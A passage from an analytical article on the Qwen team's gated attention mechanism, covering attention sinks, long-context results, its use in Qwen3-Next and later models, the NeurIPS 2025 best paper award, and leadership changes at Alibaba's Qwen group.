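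Kim and colleagues look for it in the covariance between tokens, C = YYᵀ/d, where Y holds the attention outputs and d is their length. Random matrix theory predicts how far the eigenvalues of C would spread if the outputs were pure noise. An eigenvalue above that range, called a "spike", is a sign of structure. They prove that a gate can only shrink the energy in any such pattern. This holds for every pattern, so it does not show that the gate targets sinks, and they had to measure that separately.

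They analyzed the Qwen team's released 1-billion-parameter gated model on sixteen passages of 512 tokens. They took the 64 strongest directions in the output before the gate and compared the one-third most aligned with the sinks to the one-third least aligned. After they standardized each dimension across tokens, the gate preserved 74.0% of the variance in the most aligned directions and 94.5% in the least aligned. When they replaced each token's gate factors with that token's average factor, the gate preserved 95.7% and 99.0%. The gate's selectivity therefore depends mostly on scaling different dimensions by different factors.

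The gate changes the relative prominence of sink patterns only when standardization makes every dimension count equally. Without standardization, it preserved 4.7% of the energy in sink-aligned directions and 4.4% in the others, a reduction of about 95% in both. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also found that the gate weakens strong patterns unrelated to the sinks.

Another difficulty is that the gated model may itself create much of the pattern that its gate weakens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the alignment between the strongest direction and the sinks was 0.220 in the gated model before its gate, but only 0.062 in the ungated model. On the rescaling account, this may be because a model without a gate has to keep its sinks' values small, so they leave little trace in the output. Consistent with this, the ungated model's alignment rose to 0.196 when Kim and colleagues randomly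 reassigned the value vectors among the tokens.

Their analysis of training may be more useful. Error signals from later tokens flow back to the first token's value vector in proportion to the attention they give it. The gate multiplies each signal by its own factors, so less reaches the first token. They trained two 410-million-parameter models on 15 billion tokens, one with the gate and one without. The gate reduced the error signal to the first token's value vector from 25.4 times the average for other tokens to 5.7 times, and the largest activation fell from 320 to 67. Perplexity also fell, from 29.53 to 27.99, with about the same total number of parameters, which adds to the independent evidence on accuracy.

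### Does the improvement come from removing the sink?

The gate might help because it removes the sink, or the sink might disappear as a side effect. The measurements in the 2025 paper favor the second possibility, although Qiu and colleagues do not interpret them this way. The gate shared across heads leaves 30% of attention on the first token, yet it achieves 85% of the improvement in perplexity. The headwise gate cuts that attention to 7% and achieves 88%, so the much smaller sink came with a further perplexity improvement of less than 0.01.

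The first part of the reduction in attention to the first token could still matter. The paper's text says that shared gates and value gates do not reduce this attention, but its table shows a fall from 47% to 30%.

Sun and colleagues found that gates computed from the current hidden state eliminated sinks in their 7-billion-parameter models with little effect on perplexity. Sinks were more common in models that trained well. Doubling the training data improved perplexity from 10.1 to 9.5 and raised their measure of sinks from 46.0% to 63.3%. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that sinks are a serious defect, though they don't show that sinks improve a model.

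Learned sinks offer a way to separate the two effects. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, each head has a learned number b that enters only the denominator of the softmax:

weight of token j = exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(s_k))

Here s_j is token j's score, and the sum covers all the tokens the head can attend to. If the exponentials of three scores are 6, 1 and 3 and exp(b) is 190, the weights are 0.03, 0.005 and 0.015. They sum to 0.05, and the other 95% goes to no token. The head's output can therefore be close to zero without a gate or an extreme score on a real token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with this design.

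Wang combined a learned sink of this kind with the value gate described earlier. At 124 million parameters, the learned sink lowered the loss by 0.0052, the value gate by 0.0091 and the two together by 0.0106. At 350 million, adding the gate to a model that already had a learned sink lowered the loss by 0.0089, with a standard error of 0.0027. The value gate evidently does more than let a head output almost nothing. Wang attributes this to the gate also filtering noise from individual values before the head mixes them. An output gate acts after the mixing and can't do that, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the Qwen design. StepFun's comparison is closer to that design because it tested a headwise output gate, which outperformed learned sink tokens.

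Researchers disagree about how completely learned sinks replace ordinary ones. Qiu and colleagues' 2026 study reports that learned sinks effectively remove attention sinks and massive activations from the real tokens in gpt-oss. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that the 20-billion-parameter version still has first-token sinks, particularly in its middle layers. The Qwen team averaged its attention maps over all layers, which may have hidden these sinks.

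### Extending the context to 128,000 tokens

The most striking benefit in the 2025 paper appears on texts much longer than those the models saw in training. Qiu and colleagues started with the dense models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096. These models encode each token's position by rotating its query and key through angles that depend on that position. They first slowed the rotations and trained both models on another 80 billion tokens, in sequences of 32,000. They then used YaRN to rescale the rotations for 128,000 tokens, without further training.

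The RULER benchmark tests retrieval and related tasks at each length:

| Model | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated, before YaRN | 88.89 | 85.88 | 83.15 | 79.50 | – | – |
| Gated, before YaRN | 90.56 | 87.11 | 84.61 | 79.77 | – | – |
| Ungated, after YaRN | 82.90 | 71.52 | 61.23 | 37.94 | 37.51 | 31.65 |
| Gated, after YaRN | 88.13 | 80.01 | 76.74 | 72.88 | 66.60 | 58.82 |

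Before YaRN was used to extend their context, the models scored about the same at 32,000 tokens, so Qiu and colleagues say that sinks may not hurt performance within the length a model was trained on. After the extension, the gated model led by 27 points at 128,000 tokens.

The gap was even wider at 32,000 tokens, a length both models had handled equally well before YaRN: 35 points. From there to 128,000 tokens, the ungated model lost another 6 points and the gated model lost 14. The gate therefore helps mainly by protecting the model from the change in position encoding. Its advantage might shrink if both models were trained further after YaRN, which the paper does not test.

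Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that the ungated model uses sinks to regulate its attention scores. YaRN changes those scores, and the sinks cannot adapt without training. A gated model relies more on factors computed from the current token's hidden state, which they expect to be more robust. They acknowledge having no rigorous theory of how sinks affect a model's ability to handle longer texts.

Independent evidence is scarce. In *Gated Sparse Attention*, the RULER scores for ungated and gated models, along with several other figures, duplicate the Qwen team's. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, point out that published measurements of sinks in gated models stop at 128,000 tokens. Their experiment did not reproduce the gate's effect on sinks, but it used models of about a million parameters, which provide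 little evidence about larger ones.

A better test would use YaRN to extend the context of four matched models: one with neither feature, one with a learned sink, one with the normal output gate, and one with the gate limited to 0.5–1, which leaves the first-token sink in place. If removing the first-token sink matters, the learned-sink model should perform about as well as the normal gated model, and the limited-gate model's performance should collapse. If the gating itself matters, the learned-sink model's performance should collapse. Because reports on gpt-oss conflict, the researchers would also have to check that the learned sink had displaced the first-token sink. Neither Qwen study includes this comparison.

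## Qwen3-Next, the award and the team's standing in research

Alibaba released Qwen3-Next in September 2025, four months after the preprint. It is an MoE model with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Raschka counts 48 layers, in a repeating pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one softmax attention layer with the output gate, so 12 layers use the gate from the paper.

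In *Qwen3-Next*, the Alibaba Cloud post introducing the model, the Qwen team explains this mixture as a compromise. Linear attention, which includes Gated DeltaNet, is fast but weak at recall. Softmax attention is better at recall but is slow and needs a lot of computation on long texts.

A Gated DeltaNet head stores the text so far in one matrix of fixed size, which maps keys to values. At each token, it first shrinks the whole matrix by a decay factor. It then updates the matrix so that the value returned for the current key moves partway toward the token's actual value. For simplicity, suppose values are single numbers, the matrix returns 4 for the current key, the decay factor is 0.5, the new value is 10 and the head corrects half of the error. The decay lowers the 4 to 2, leaving an error of 8, and the correction raises the 2 to 6. Since the matrix never grows, the computation per token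 stays constant, but the head cannot recover every earlier token exactly. The softmax layers can still access each earlier token directly.

### What the gate contributes to Qwen3-Next

The team says it added the gate to the softmax layers "to reduce low-rank issues in attention" and to help eliminate attention sinks and massive activations, and so keep the model numerically stable. Both reasons come from the 2025 paper, and the team's later measurements of Qwen3-Next largely support the second.

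According to Alibaba Cloud, the Qwen3-Next base model beat Qwen3-32B, a dense model, on most benchmarks with 9.3% of the training compute. It is unknown how much the gate contributed to that improvement, because the team changed many other things at once. It raised the number of experts from 128 to 512, trained the model to predict several tokens ahead, replaced the normalization layers and applied the position encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions. Alibaba Cloud's post doesn't compare the model with an otherwise identical one that lacks the gate.

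The team also doubled the length of each head's vectors from 128 to 256, which addresses the same problem as the gate. This doubles the maximum rank of a head's combined value and output matrices, with or without a gate. If low rank was limiting the older models, both changes should have helped.

Qwen3-Next processes text more than ten times as fast as Qwen3-32B at context lengths beyond 32,000 tokens. The speedup must come chiefly from the Gated DeltaNet layers and the small number of active parameters, because the attention gate only adds computation.

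A later experiment suggests how much mixing layer types can improve performance. For *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the team trained three 25-billion-parameter MoE models on 480 billion tokens each. The model with softmax attention in every layer averaged 49.87 over nine benchmarks. The average rose to 51.15 when attention in three of every four layers was limited to the last 128 tokens, and to 53.81 when those layers used Gated DeltaNet instead. The team warns that these results do not show which component causes each improvement.

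### Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

Qwen3.5 brought the three-to-one pattern into Alibaba's main model line. Its 397-billion-parameter version has 45 Gated DeltaNet layers and 15 softmax attention layers, by Raschka's count.

The team described Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August 2026. It has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, and another 51 billion in lookup tables for short sequences of tokens. A server can keep these tables in ordinary memory instead of on its AI chips. The base model beat a 397-billion-parameter predecessor on eight of fourteen benchmarks, using about a ninth of the training computation.

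The model began training with the usual three-to-one pattern. Late in training, the team replaced its full softmax layers with Qwen Sparse Attention, in which each token attends to only part of the text. A small scoring network averages the keys in each block of four consecutive tokens and compares each average with the current token. It then selects the 512 highest-scoring blocks. Softmax attention runs over those 2,048 tokens, plus any recent ones that do not yet fill a block. At a length of one million tokens, this makes attention 7.6 times faster when the model processes a prompt and 4.9 times faster when it generates text. The average score over eight benchmarks was 76.8, slightly above the 75.9 for full attention.

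The model almost certainly keeps the output gate, although the team's description of sparse attention does not mention it. Elsewhere in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the team discusses which optimizer suits "the attention output gate" and reports that AdamW was as good as Muon or slightly better. The two mechanisms are compatible because sparse attention selects tokens before the softmax and the gate scales the result afterwards. The training loss also stayed within roughly 0.0001 of the full-attention version's, which would be surprising if the team had removed a gate the model had relied on since the start of training.

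The gate also has a practical use that the 2025 paper did not test. The team found that it could store the hidden state in 8 bits per number instead of 16 with almost no loss in quality. It partly credits the attention gate, which helps keep the values in a narrow range. Bondarenko and colleagues had added a gate for a similar purpose in 2023.

The Qwen team also uses sigmoid gates in other parts of the design. The original Gated DeltaNet used SiLU in its output gate, and the team reports consistent improvements from replacing it with a sigmoid, in line with the 2025 comparison.

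### Adoption by other developers

At least two developers outside Alibaba have put the gate in large models. StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash has the headwise version, and Arcee AI's Trinity Large has the elementwise version in all 60 of its attention layers. Forty-five of those layers attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens, and the other fifteen can attend to the whole text. Raschka points out that the gate can be used without Gated DeltaNet, as it is in Trinity Large.

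The developers of gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash chose learned sinks instead. Some companies keep their architectures secret, so outsiders cannot fully count how many use each method.

### The award and its committee's reasons

In late November 2025, NeurIPS (2025) announced awards for four best papers and three runners-up. The gated attention paper was one of three best papers from the main track, and the fourth came from the datasets and benchmarks track. The announcement lists the winners alphabetically by title, so their order is not a ranking.

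The committee had fourteen members. None worked at Alibaba, and several were at competitors, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft. (Two were at MIT and the University of Edinburgh, where two of the paper's co-authors also worked.)

In explaining the award, the committee first cites more than thirty experiments, on MoE and dense models, as evidence of a consistent improvement in performance. It also credits the analyses of training stability, attention sinks and longer contexts. It notes that the gate is easy to implement and says, "we expect this idea to be widely adopted". It also praises the researchers for sharing their results during "a move away from open sharing of scientific results around LLMs".

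Qiu and colleagues attribute the gate's effect to non-linearity and sparsity, and include both terms in their title, but the committee mentions neither. The award therefore supports the finding that the gate works more than it supports the paper's explanation of why. This is sensible, since researchers still disagree considerably about the explanation.

A year later, the forecast of wide adoption looks partly right. The gate has become standard in Qwen's models, and two other developers have used it at large scale, which is quick progress for a change to such a basic component. But two outside adopters are not wide adoption, and learned sinks are a serious competing method.

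The award was for research on model architecture. The committee did not assess how Alibaba tests its models for dangerous abilities or guards against misuse, so the prize is not evidence that the company's safety practices are good or bad.

### How selective the award was

NeurIPS (2025), in its fact sheet for the conference, counts 21,575 submissions, 5,290 accepted papers and 87 oral presentations. The percentages that follow depend heavily on the denominator:

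| Group | Number | Share of submissions | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 5,290 | 24.5% | 100% |
| Oral presentations | 87 | 0.40% | 1.6% |
| Best papers and runners-up | 7 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| Best papers | 4 | 0.02% | 0.08% |

An oral presentation put the paper in the top 0.4% of submissions and the top 1.6% of accepted papers. The award was rarer, going to about one submission in 5,400. The rates for the main track alone may differ somewhat, because the fact sheet does not divide the counts by track.

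The prize is rare, which makes it seem a more precise measure of quality than it is. A committee that picks four papers from thousands has to choose among many good ones, and a different committee might well have chosen others.

### What the award says about the team

Alibaba Cloud says the award recognizes "pioneering research" and compares the gate to noise-canceling headphones that filter out irrelevant information. The analogy fits the 2025 explanation but leaves out the team's later view that the gate mainly replaces a form of rescaling. Alibaba Cloud also says the study compared more than thirty variants of MoE and dense models "trained on a 3.5-trillion-token dataset", a phrase from the paper's abstract. The committee's statement makes clear that the amount of training data ranged from 400 billion to 3.5 trillion tokens, but readers of the phrase could easily conclude that every variant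 was trained on the full 3.5 trillion.

On a favorable reading, the award shows that the team is a leading research group that publishes what its competitors withhold. The team's later work is better evidence for this than the prize. In January 2026, several of the same researchers published a substantially different account of why their gate works. The August 2026 report describes both failed and successful ideas. For example, letting each layer read only two of the four branches of the widened hidden state hardly affected results during pretraining, but quality fell clearly after post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into a finished assistant. Removing the position encoding from the softmax layers also looked harmless at first, but the finished model was then more likely to generate text endlessly. Such findings are expensive to obtain, and a company could easily keep them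 to itself.

Openness also serves Alibaba, which sells access to Qwen models through its cloud service and benefits when developers build on them. This commercial interest doesn't make the published results less useful to others.

Output gates were not new, which supports a more skeptical reading. The paper's advance was a careful comparison at large scale, and the committee writes that such work is "possible only with access to industrial scale computing resources". Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so one variant of the 15-billion-parameter model needed about 6 × 10²¹ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 4,200 hours. By this rough calculation, thirty such runs would occupy a thousand chips for a little over five days.

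That is beyond the means of most university groups but modest for a large AI company. Computing power therefore helps explain why a company did this work rather than a university, but not why the Qwen team did it before other companies that also had the means, or why it published the results.

Four of the gated attention paper's thirteen authors were at universities, so credit for the work also extends beyond Alibaba. One of them, Songlin Yang of MIT, had also led the 2024 paper that introduced Gated DeltaNet. Qwen3-Next therefore drew on outside researchers for both its gated attention and its Gated DeltaNet layers. Still, the gated attention paper's first three authors and its last author were all from Qwen.

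The independent judgments of the paper, from the award committee and Raschka, are favorable but narrower than Alibaba's. Raschka accepts the experimental findings but cautions that they are "not guarantees for every architecture". Neither Raschka nor the committee compares the Qwen team with other research groups. One prize for one paper can't establish how the team ranks against them, but it does show that the team can produce research that leading outside scientists consider among the year's best.

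### The team and its honors since the award

The team's leadership has changed several times since the award. Qwen's technical lead, Junyang Lin, who was the paper's last author and a corresponding author, left in early March 2026. In *传阿里首席科学家周靖人将离职*, a report for the Chinese trade site DoNews, Yang Liang (2026) attributes Lin's departure to a disagreement over splitting up the model team. Jingren Zhou, another co-author, took direct charge of Qwen.

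In June, Alibaba made Zhou its chief scientist and the head of a new research institute. It also merged its large-model division with another laboratory to form Token Foundry, which reports directly to the chief executive, according to TMTPost's *据报道，阿里首席科学家周靖人已提交离职申请*. Both Chinese outlets then reported a rumor that Zhou had resigned, which Alibaba denied, according to TMTPost's *周靖人没走，但阿里AI的决策层正在慢性消耗*.

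In late November 2026, the Qwen team denied that its head of post-training, Zhou Hao, had left and said it would sue the publisher of the rumor, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief's departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). Zhou Hao was not an author of the gated attention paper.

The group that developed the gate has been more stable than the management above it. Five of the paper's nine Qwen authors are among the ten core contributors to the August 2026 report, including Zihan Qiu and Zekun Wang, the first two names on both. A third, Dayiheng Liu, has since become head of Qwen's language models, according to two employees cited in The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. Lin, Zhou, Le Yu and Fei Huang are not among the report's contributors, though Yu and Huang may still be at the company.

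Qwen did not repeat its best paper win at NeurIPS 2026. The four best papers in the main track came from other institutions, including Nvidia, Google Research and MIT (NetEase, *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！*, 2026). So few papers win that missing out in one year is very little evidence of a team's quality.

Alibaba researchers shared an award at ICML 2026, another leading machine learning conference. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, name *The Flexibility Trap*, a paper on language models that can generate words in any order, as one of two outstanding papers. Cheng (2026), in *ICML放榜！清华阿里拿下最高奖，谷歌DeepMind再封经典*, reports that a group at Tsinghua University led the work with co-authors from Alibaba. One co-author has the same name as a Qwen author, Bo Zheng, but the name is common and they may be different people, so it is unclear whether the award can be credited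 to Qwen.
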